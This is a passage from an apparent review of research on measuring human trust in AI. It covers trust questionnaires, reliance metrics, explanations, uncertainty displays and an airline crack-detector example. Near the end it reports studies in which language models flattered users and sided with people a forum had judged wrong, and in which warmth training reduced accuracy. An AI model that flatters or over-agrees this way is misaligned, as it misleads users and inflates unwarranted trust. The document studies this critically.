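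Malle and Ullman's scale avoids this by scoring performance trust and moral trust separately. People rate how well 16 words or short phrases fit a system. The performance items include "skilled" and "can count on", and the moral items include "authentic" and "has integrity". Separate scores are useful because the importance of each kind of trust varies between systems. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

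The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, four about how well users think they understand the system and five about how well they think it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that defence researchers wanted such a scale because they had previously inferred trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. The two scores could show that a mechanic thinks the detector works well but doesn't think she understands how it works.

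Asking people to rate their own understanding of an AI system cannot reveal who wrongly believes they understand it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, introduced 418 people in the UK to an AI that looks for skin cancer. Before the main task, they rated their understanding of it at 5.65 out of 7 on average. Someone who had misunderstood the introduction could have given an equally high rating.

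### Problems with wording and scoring

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, that the original form of Jian's checklist itself skews people's ratings towards the positive. The order of the statements is one possible cause, since all five suspicious statements come before the favourable ones. A constant skew does little harm when researchers compare two crews who filled in the same form. It matters more when a company reports that its users' trust is "above the midpoint", because the form may have raised the ratings to that level.

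Researchers also change the statements. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter a validated questionnaire, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used Jian's checklist, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Benk and colleagues note that the German translation recommends scoring trust and distrust separately, while the English original treats them as opposites, which makes German and English results hard to compare.

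Some researchers have tried to repair the checklist. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two studies that tested the full version and a short form. Everett and colleagues list a three-statement version with an internal consistency of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, which means that people who agree with one statement nearly always agree with the others. Three statements that mean almost the same thing will easily produce a high figure, so the figure is not evidence that the trust score reflects what the system can do or predicts what its users will do.

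### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian's team treated distrust as the low end of trust. In their data, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. Researchers who accept this view reverse the ratings of the statements that express distrust, then average all 12 ratings. Others think people can trust and distrust a system at once, so they calculate a separate score for each.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the two approaches with 1,485 US residents. They made four videos: a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly, a chatbot that made mistakes such as calling the sky brown, an automated car that drove safely, and an automated car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Each participant watched one chatbot video and one car video, one showing a good performance and the other a bad one, and filled in the checklist after each. The average scores, out of 7,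 were as follows.

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, apparent failure to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

They then compared a statistical model in which a single attitude lies behind all 12 ratings with one in which trust and distrust are separate. The single-attitude model missed all three of the fit criteria they relied on. The two-attitude model met two of them, so it described the answers better but still imperfectly. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95. Part of this correlation arises because some videos showed good systems and others showed bad ones. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

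This could still be an effect of wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread or ignore negative statements. They reply that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two relate differently to people's emotions. For example, positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. This is some evidence that the two are separate, but people who tend to agree with positive words would produce a similar pattern. The experiment provides good reason to report two scores, but it doesn't settle whether people have two attitudes.

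A combined score can hide important differences even if the theoretical question stays open. Suppose a new mechanic has little reason to trust or distrust the crack detector, and her ratings average 2 on the trust statements and 1 on the distrust statements. An experienced colleague knows that it is excellent on compressor blades and terrible on turbine blades, and his ratings average 6 and 6.6. Reversing the distrust ratings, as is usual, gives both mechanics a combined score of about 4.1. She needs information about the detector, while he may already know when to use it.

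His different view of each contract would also easily explain his mixed feelings, without assuming two separate attitudes. Asking him about each type of blade separately would be clearer than asking whether he both trusts and distrusts the detector.

### How researchers use trust questionnaires

Benk and colleagues collected 1,156 articles, published between 2000 and 2023, that measured people's trust in AI. They read 128 of the most cited, chosen from every discipline, so their detailed figures describe influential studies rather than typical ones. About 58% of these studies used standard questionnaires, with Jian's checklist the most common, while in 27% the researchers wrote at least some of the statements themselves. The remaining standard measures came from 51 sources, most of which appeared in only one or two studies.

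The most cited article introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. It asked people questions such as whether they would trust a prediction, but never defined trust. The second most cited, on self-driving cars, adapted its questionnaire statements from research on online shopping. Those statements may not suit cars, because trusting a car to brake in time is different from trusting a shop to deliver an order.

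Nearly 44% of the 128 articles applied no theoretical model of trust in AI, and only six based their hypotheses about trust on one. About 69% measured trust once. Studies that measure trust once can compare people who used a good system with people who used a bad one, but they cannot show whether a person's trust changes when the system gets better or worse. That change is what matters for warranted trust in a crew that will use the same system for years.

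### What people say and what they do

Population surveys cover much broader questions than these studies do. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall. People trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI that manages staff. Trust was higher in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. In a separate review of more than 500 studies, average trust ranged from about 47 out of 100 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia.

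Everett and colleagues warn that differences between countries may partly reflect who took part, how people in each country use rating scales, and whether the statements mean the same thing everywhere. Even a perfect survey could not show whether Malaysians trust AI too much or Spaniards too little, because "AI overall" is not a system anyone can test, and willingness to trust it does not specify a contract, meaning what the AI is trusted to do. A government might use such figures to learn where people will resist a new service, but not to judge whether that resistance is mistaken.

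People's answers to questions about trust don't reliably show what they will do. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted a system but didn't use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or thought the risks were high. In a preprint covering several cultures, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but the two kinds of advice changed their judgements by similar amounts.

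Evidence that trust scales predict behaviour is patchy. Everett and colleagues list 12 scales and record tests of predictive validity for three of them. Scharowski and colleagues left the link between Jian's checklist and reliance to future research. Gutzwiller and colleagues accept that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on technology or obey its alarms. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has become merely a convenient word for researchers, and cite work in which trust did not predict whether people would use AI or rely on it appropriately.

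People who use an AI heavily while distrusting it may be behaving sensibly. Suppose a programmer gets 100 pieces of code from an AI, 20 of which are faulty, and her tests catch 90% of the faults. She distrusts the AI and tests everything, so two faults get through. If the AI's developer persuades her to trust it more and she tests only half the code, about 11 get through. A developer whose target is trust would see her low trust score as a failure, but raising it would make her work worse.

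Another programmer might give the AI the same low trust score but accept all its code untested because she has a deadline, and all 20 faults would get through. Her distrust is warranted but does not help her. She needs more time or a tool that makes checking faster, and the developer could not learn this from her trust score. Usage figures would not help either, because both programmers use the AI for everything.

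### Why the same score fits warranted and unwarranted trust

Two hangar crews might both rate their trust in a crack detector at 5.5 out of 7, even though only one crew's trust is warranted. That crew has followed the detector's results on hundreds of engines that mechanics later took apart, while the other gave its rating because it likes the screen.

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, argue that a score such as 5 out of 7 has no clear meaning without a model that relates trust to things like risk and the system's actual trustworthiness. Nobody knows whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The same score for a self-driving car may also mean one thing when a mistake would cause a delay and another when it would kill a passenger. They consider the reply that experiments only need to compare scores, for example between two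 ways of explaining an AI's decisions. But a designer who simply adopts the higher-scoring explanation may be choosing the more persuasive one rather than the more informative one.

Asking the crews why they trust the detector would help only a little. The second crew might sincerely say that it trusts the detector because it works. Asked whether they would trust it less if it got worse, both crews would surely say yes. But the second crew's prediction about itself would be wrong, because it would not notice the change.

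Questionnaire scores become more informative when researchers vary the system's ability, as Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Scharowski and colleagues did this with their videos, and trust in the chatbot fell from 4.57 to 2.00 when its answers were wrong. But the errors were obvious, such as saying that the sky is brown. The result therefore shows that people's trust responds to blatant failures, which most designers would already expect.

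Ventura and colleagues ran a harder test, in which participants could not easily see the AI's failures. Each participant looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. The AI's accuracy differed across five sets of images. Participants rated each prediction as they went, and completed the 30-statement Trust in AI Scale before and after the task.

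The set of images explained 6.4% of the variation in ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in final questionnaire scores. Adding background information about each participant raised the explained variation in questionnaire scores by 14.5 percentage points, and the only significant predictor among these additions was a person's general inclination to trust AI. A high questionnaire score may therefore reflect the person more than the AI.

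The participants never learned the correct diagnoses and could judge the AI only by its own cues, so the experiment does not show that people ignore good evidence. Mechanics are in a similar position until a missed crack is discovered, and the experiment suggests that their questionnaire scores would probably stay much the same if the detector became less accurate.

Ventura and colleagues also calculated the gap between each person's trust and the AI's actual performance. For ratings of individual predictions, the set of images explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in quality. This is weak evidence, because the gap changes with the AI's performance even if trust stays the same. If two people give a trust rating of 70, and the AI is right in 70% of one person's cases and 90% of the other's, the gaps are 0 and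 20 even if neither person noticed how well the AI performed.

Asking directly about trustworthiness did little to separate it from trust. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The three ratings had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants seem to have treated them as nearly the same question.

### What questionnaires are good for

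An airline that knows how well its detector works can use a questionnaire to find disuse. If the detector catches 95% of cracks in tests on long-haul engines but the mechanics rate their trust in it at 2 out of 7, they probably trust it too little. Separate scores can then suggest a remedy. Low trust with low distrust suggests that the mechanics lack knowledge of the detector, which the airline could address by showing them the test results. High distrust suggests that something has gone wrong, and low moral trust might lead managers to ask how the company uses the detector's records.

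Questionnaires can also track changes in trust if researchers use them more than once. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test. In each round they chose which image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and marked their current level of trust on a line. Such ratings show when trust rises or falls, and comparing each person's ratings with her own earlier ones reduces the effect of how trusting she is in general.

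Outcome bias (judging a decision by how things turned out) and a contrast effect (judging something by comparison with something else) both significantly affected how people in the memory test adjusted their trust. A fall in trust is therefore a reason to check whether the system has become worse, but not proof that it has. Steady trust after a failed accuracy test is more worrying, since it suggests that the crew has not noticed the failure.

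The third use of questionnaires is to learn which cues affect people's trust. If an airline shows half its mechanics a plain screen and half a polished one, with the same detector behind both, any reliable difference in trust comes from the screen. The questionnaire can therefore reveal trust that the detector's ability doesn't warrant.

How an experimenter asks about trust affects which cues appear to influence it. Ventura and colleagues varied what people saw before they began rating an AI's predictions. Some saw examples in which the AI was confident, some saw examples in which it was unsure, and one group also learned that blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Whether the AI was confident or unsure in the examples made no significant difference. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the AI's weaknesses affected ratings of individual predictions,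 but it had no significant effect on responses to the 30-statement questionnaire once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds.

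## Controlled experiments on when people follow AI advice

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only roughly predict how they use its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. Many experimenters therefore give participants advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and record how they use it.

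In the usual design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people from a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, choosing each time between their own prediction and the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

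Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a design with two or more steps. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gives another reason to collect this first answer: participants who see the advice straight away have less incentive to engage with the question, so they may accept an unrealistic amount of bad advice.

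In many workplaces, though, the advice comes first. If the airline's crack detector has already marked a blade when the mechanic opens the photograph, she may look less carefully than someone who has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A two-step experiment would then underestimate her over-reliance.

### Measures of reliance

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, including those the person would have given anyway. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it excludes those cases. Neither measure accounts for who was right, so a high value could reflect good judgement or blind obedience.

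Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. These measures account for who was right, but they include some cases in which the AI changed nothing. If a mechanic and an AI crack detector both miss a crack, this counts as over-reliance even if the mechanic had decided there was no crack before she saw the AI's advice.

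Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with two measures that avoid this problem. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrects by taking the AI's advice, counting only cases in which the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct answers that she keeps, counting only cases in which the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on both. The two scores add up to 1 in each case because the person's choice doesn't depend on who is right. A total above 1 shows some ability to tell good advice from bad.

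### What average accuracy hides

Suppose the airline tests two interfaces for the detector, and a mechanic makes 100 engine checks with each. Before she sees any advice, she and the AI are both right in 35 checks and both wrong in 5. Only the AI is right in 40, and only the mechanic is right in 20. Alone, she would get 55 right and the AI would get 75. Assume she never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

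With interface A, she scores 0.60 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. She keeps the 35 right answers she shares with the AI, corrects 24 of the 40 errors the AI could help her with, and keeps 12 of the 20 right answers the AI disputes, for a total of 71 right answers. With interface B, her relative AI reliance is 0.85 and her relative self-reliance is 0.25, so she gets 35 + 34 + 5 = 74 right.

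| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 72% | 89% |
| Switch rate | 53% | 82% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice accepted) | 52% | 80% |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 21% | 8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 71 | 74 |
| Right decisions after a change of aircraft | 71 | 62 |

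When the mechanic and the AI disagree, she accepts 60% of the AI's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice with interface A, compared with 85% and 75% with interface B. She is therefore better at telling right advice from wrong with A. Her average accuracy is higher with B only because she follows the AI more often and it happens to be right in most of their disagreements. An airline that compared only average accuracy would choose B.

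Now suppose the airline brings in a new type of aircraft, on which the AI is weaker and the mechanic is stronger. Only the AI is right in 20 checks, and only the mechanic is right in 40. If she treats its advice as she did before, she still makes 71 right decisions with interface A (35 + 12 + 24), but 62 with B (35 + 17 + 10). She would make 75 without any AI, so she now makes 4 fewer right decisions with A and 13 fewer with B.

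With these scores, B beats A only if the AI is right in more than about 58% of disagreements. The airline cannot learn this threshold from the totals of 71 and 74, and it may not notice when the balance changes. It also cannot tell from them that a mechanic who always sided with whichever was right in a disagreement would score 95 on either type of aircraft.

Bo and colleagues also calculate the ratio of how often people follow good advice to how often they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. Interface A scores 1.5 and B about 1.1, so A ranks higher. But the ratio can also be high for someone who rarely follows the AI's advice. A mechanic who accepted 10% of the good advice and 5% of the bad would score 2, yet on the original aircraft she would make only 58 right decisions. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

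### Changing the system and measuring trust again

Even good scores on these measures don't show that people trust the system because of its quality. Jacovi and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse (or replace it with one that is always right), and then measure trust again.

The airline could run this test in a training hangar, using blades whose condition its engineers already know. The mechanics would work with the normal detector for a week, then with a degraded version that has the same screen. The wording and length of its messages would also have to stay the same, since these might affect trust by themselves.

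An important limit of the test is that trust may move in the right direction but by far too little. Suppose the mechanics see 200 cracked blades in each week. The normal detector misses 10, the mechanics accept 90% of its all-clears, and 9 cracks get through. The degraded detector misses 100. The mechanics grow slightly more suspicious and accept only 85% of its all-clears, so 85 cracks get through. With enough mechanics, the fall from 90% to 85% would be statistically significant, and the airline might correctly report that the crew's trust responds to the detector's quality, even though the response is far too small to keep the aircraft safe. The airline has to compare the change in trust with the change that the extra errors warrant.

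An experiment on medical questions found a similar pattern. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave each of 192 people eight chatbot answers, four right and four wrong. Those who saw the answers without any added information accepted about 83% of the right ones but still accepted about 52% of the wrong ones. The difference shows that they responded to quality. However, the experiment varied the quality of single answers, not of the whole system, so it was not quite the test that Jacovi and colleagues have in mind.

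When trust stays the same across conditions, the result can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that their AI had no information about marital status, the most useful item for predicting income. These participants relied on the AI about as much as the others did. That was reasonable, because the AI was 83% accurate without this item and 84% accurate with it. However, people who ignored the AI's abilities would have behaved the same way. A larger drop in accuracy would have separated the two explanations.

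### What participants have to lose

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring vulnerability to a system's mistakes, so an experiment on trust needs a task in which mistakes matter. They also want the task to take real effort, because people who can easily find the answer themselves don't depend on the AI, though an easy task can still be suitable if the stakes are high enough. They applied these conditions to a collection of seven sets of language tasks used to study explanations, and only two or three sets passed. In one of these, the task is to decide whether a long article about a clinical trial reports a significant effect of a treatment. The sets that failed include short exercises in logic and common sense, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

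Most experiments meet the condition weakly, if at all. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28, plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for right answers. The average bonus was seven cents. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when the right answer was worth much more than the effort of finding it. Experiments with tiny rewards may therefore exaggerate over-reliance. But participants also have no departure deadline or manager who will ask why they overruled the AI, and both could make a mechanic follow its advice more often.

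The participants also differ from most professional users. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices at the task, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. A novice who doubts the AI may have no better answer, while an experienced mechanic can often check a blade in another way. These experiments are therefore more useful for comparing interfaces than for predicting how many errors mechanics will miss, and even those comparisons may not hold for experts.

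### Explanations of the advice

Developers have tried many additions to an AI's advice to help people use it better, but Raees and Papangelis found mixed results. Seven studies reported a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Among the methods they reviewed, explanations that set out a deductive argument had a positive influence, while those that gave similar examples or named the most important features of a case had no effect. The review counts results without pooling effect sizes, and some of its categories contain a single study, so it can't show which method works best.

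Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them recognise the AI's errors. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to detect deception, and explanations made their final answers more accurate. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the explanations had made participants more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Because the AI was so much more accurate than the participants, any change that made them accept its answers more often would have raised their accuracy, as interface B did for the mechanic.

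In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples took more of the AI's correct advice than people who saw only the important features, but they kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise. For example, the drop in people keeping their own correct answers (relative self-reliance) could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

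Measures of appropriate reliance can have a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the AI was wrong, participants overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

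Some experiments found that explanations did not improve accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although they had been told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence still rose. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, also cite a pooled analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations.

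*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice raised participants' confidence slightly and that explanations did not raise it further. An explanation may also fail to help people judge an answer. If the detector's explanation for flagging a blade is a dark line near the edge, the mechanic still has to find out whether the line is a crack or a scratch. Bo and colleagues similarly argue that the best aids help people verify a recommendation and need not make the whole system transparent.

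### Displays of the AI's uncertainty

An AI's confidence in a single answer seems more useful than its average accuracy, because people could use it to decide which answers to doubt. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling some participants how often the AI was right on similar cases, such as "9 times out of 10". These participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high. Participants who did not see the figure switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The effect held even in groups that had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it.

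The figure improved calibration but did not significantly improve accuracy. People alone were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from trusting it more. When its confidence was low, people's own predictions were no better than the AI's, because those cases were hard for them too. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

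One sentence in a chatbot's answer may be well founded and the next a guess. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing this uncertainty. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The control group saw no uncertainty information. Participants could follow links or search the web before they accepted or rejected an answer.

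Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot in 73% of cases, compared with 67% in the control group. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the chatbot had been right 80% of the time, the highlighting would have appeared successful, because the same changes would have raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

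The diagram of reasoning steps barely changed agreement but reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the control group, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have shown the uncertainty clearly enough for people to feel able to judge the answer from it. Some evidence supports this, since these participants searched more when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. But they were right no more often than the control group, and they relied more on evidence from the chatbot itself and less on independent evidence.

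None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. Chatbots are often overconfident when wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such cases to reflect current methods. A display cannot help people find errors if the AI's uncertainty is no higher when it is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the displays developers can offer now than about how people would respond to accurate ones.

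Bo and colleagues also highlighted uncertain words, but found nearly the opposite effect on reliance. About 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong. On these questions, highlighting made people more likely to reject wrong advice and keep their own answers, though those were sometimes wrong too. It also seemed to make them reject more good advice, but this effect was not statistically significant.

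The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Bo's participants answered alone first and worked on puzzles, while Villavicencio's saw the advice immediately and worked on medical facts they could look up. Developers can't assume that showing words in red will make users more careful.

### Warnings and disclosed limits

Bo and colleagues also tried a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the advice because the AI might lack information about their situation. On the logic questions, it was the only one of their three methods that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance. It had no such benefit in the bean task. They warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

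Participants were right on 36.0% of the logic questions before they saw any advice and 46.1% afterwards. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%, so they gained about 10 of a possible 26 points. The advice was right half the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following it. None of the methods significantly changed accuracy.

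A more specific warning might do better than a general disclaimer. In the skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the group that learned how blurring or rotating a picture affected the AI rated their trust in its predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that received the least information. Learning about a weakness may therefore be linked to greater trust, perhaps because people take openness as a sign of quality.

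That interpretation is uncertain, because the group warned about the weakness also saw examples of confident and unsure predictions. Another group saw those examples without the warning, and its trust did not differ significantly from the warned group's. Ventura and colleagues count the result as partial support for disclosing limits, but they call the differences inconsistent.

They also found no evidence that people became better calibrated over 15 cases, but they could not reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case. We can infer little from this about longer experience at work, because participants never found out which predictions were right. A mechanic who takes engines apart sees which cracks the detector missed, and so has much more feedback to learn from.

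### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think about a question before they can accept the AI's answer, such as answering first or working through part of the reasoning themselves. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with a positive influence, along with getting a second opinion. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such steps reduced over-reliance.

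Bo and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it. Participants had to work out which option the argument supported on the logic questions, and do the last step of the calculation on the bean questions. In both tasks, this made them better at keeping their own judgement when the advice was bad. It also took them significantly longer.

Hiding the answer significantly increased under-reliance on good advice when any movement towards the AI's estimate counted as reliance, but not under stricter definitions. Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards that estimate. Someone who first guesses 400 beans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 500 has moved a quarter of the way. People moved at least part of the way in about 80% of cases and adopted nearly all of the advice in 33%.

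A forcing step that added 30 seconds to each of 200 blades a day would take up 100 minutes of a mechanic's time. The airline could save most of that by using the step only when the detector's confidence was low. But this works only if confidence is low for the blades the detector gets wrong, and a detector tested on one type of engine may make high-confidence errors on another.

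## Experiments on how an AI's manner changes trust

An AI's manner is how it presents its answers: how sure it sounds, how much it explains, how friendly it is and how readily it takes the user's side. Developers can change all of this without making the answers more accurate. In Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, researchers change a system's ability but not its appearance, then check whether trust changes. In experiments on manner, researchers instead change the presentation while accuracy stays the same or falls.

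If people's trust rises in such an experiment, better performance can't be the cause, so the additional trust is unwarranted. The rest of their trust may still be well founded. If a mechanic rates her trust in the crack detector at 5 out of 7 because of its record, and at 6 after an update makes its messages friendlier, only the added point comes from the messages.

### Confident wording and long explanations

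Researchers can extract from a language model a probability that its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users miss. They showed 301 US residents 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

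The first 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, the models' internal probabilities gave 75% to 78%, and participants' estimates gave only 59% to 60%. The explanations therefore left out most of the information about likely errors that the probabilities contained.

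Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than usual, and the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Participants used to better results would have guessed too high. The choice of questions is a less convincing explanation for participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones.

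For the other 179 participants, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths, and any answer could appear with any combination. People gave higher estimates when the explanation sounded sure and lower ones when it expressed doubt. These differences in trust were unwarranted, because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence or the answer's accuracy.

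Length had a similar effect. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in short explanations than in these bare statements, and most confident in long ones. Yet they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the evidence favoured there being no real difference between the two. A detector that writes a paragraph about each blade might be trusted more than one that prints "no crack", without helping mechanics notice its mistakes.

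### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users too much or to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case where someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

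Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, comparing an AI that endorsed a person's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. All participants then rated themselves and the adviser on seven-point scales, using Malle and Ullman's questionnaire for trust. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points.

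| Rating | Imagined conflict, reply warm or machine-like (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
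| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

By the forum's verdict, the flattering replies to the imagined conflicts broke the contract "tells me when I am in the wrong", and the critical replies kept it. Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering adviser more, although it was less trustworthy under this contract, and they thought it had more integrity and skill. They often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

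The effects on trust were modest, at around half a point, and may have arisen because flattery raised trust or because criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition to separate these explanations, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats are also limited as evidence of unwarranted trust, because no forum had judged those conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and an AI that agreed with them would have been correct.

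Flattery changes an AI's verdict as well as its tone. To separate the two, the first experiment presented both approving and disapproving replies in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like style. People responded mainly to whether the reply took their side. Style alone had no significant overall effect on trust, on the rated quality of the reply or on how people judged their own behaviour, which suggests that friendliness does not always increase trust.

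In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were the same. People who thought the writer was human reported more trust, especially moral trust, but flattery influenced both groups' judgements by similar amounts. Labelling a reply "written by AI" may therefore lower users' reported trust without making them any harder to sway.

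### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone leaves a model's answers unchanged, as a developer may assume. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content and factual accuracy the same. The new versions expressed more empathy, used more informal language and validated the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models on these responses and checked that people found the trained models warmer.

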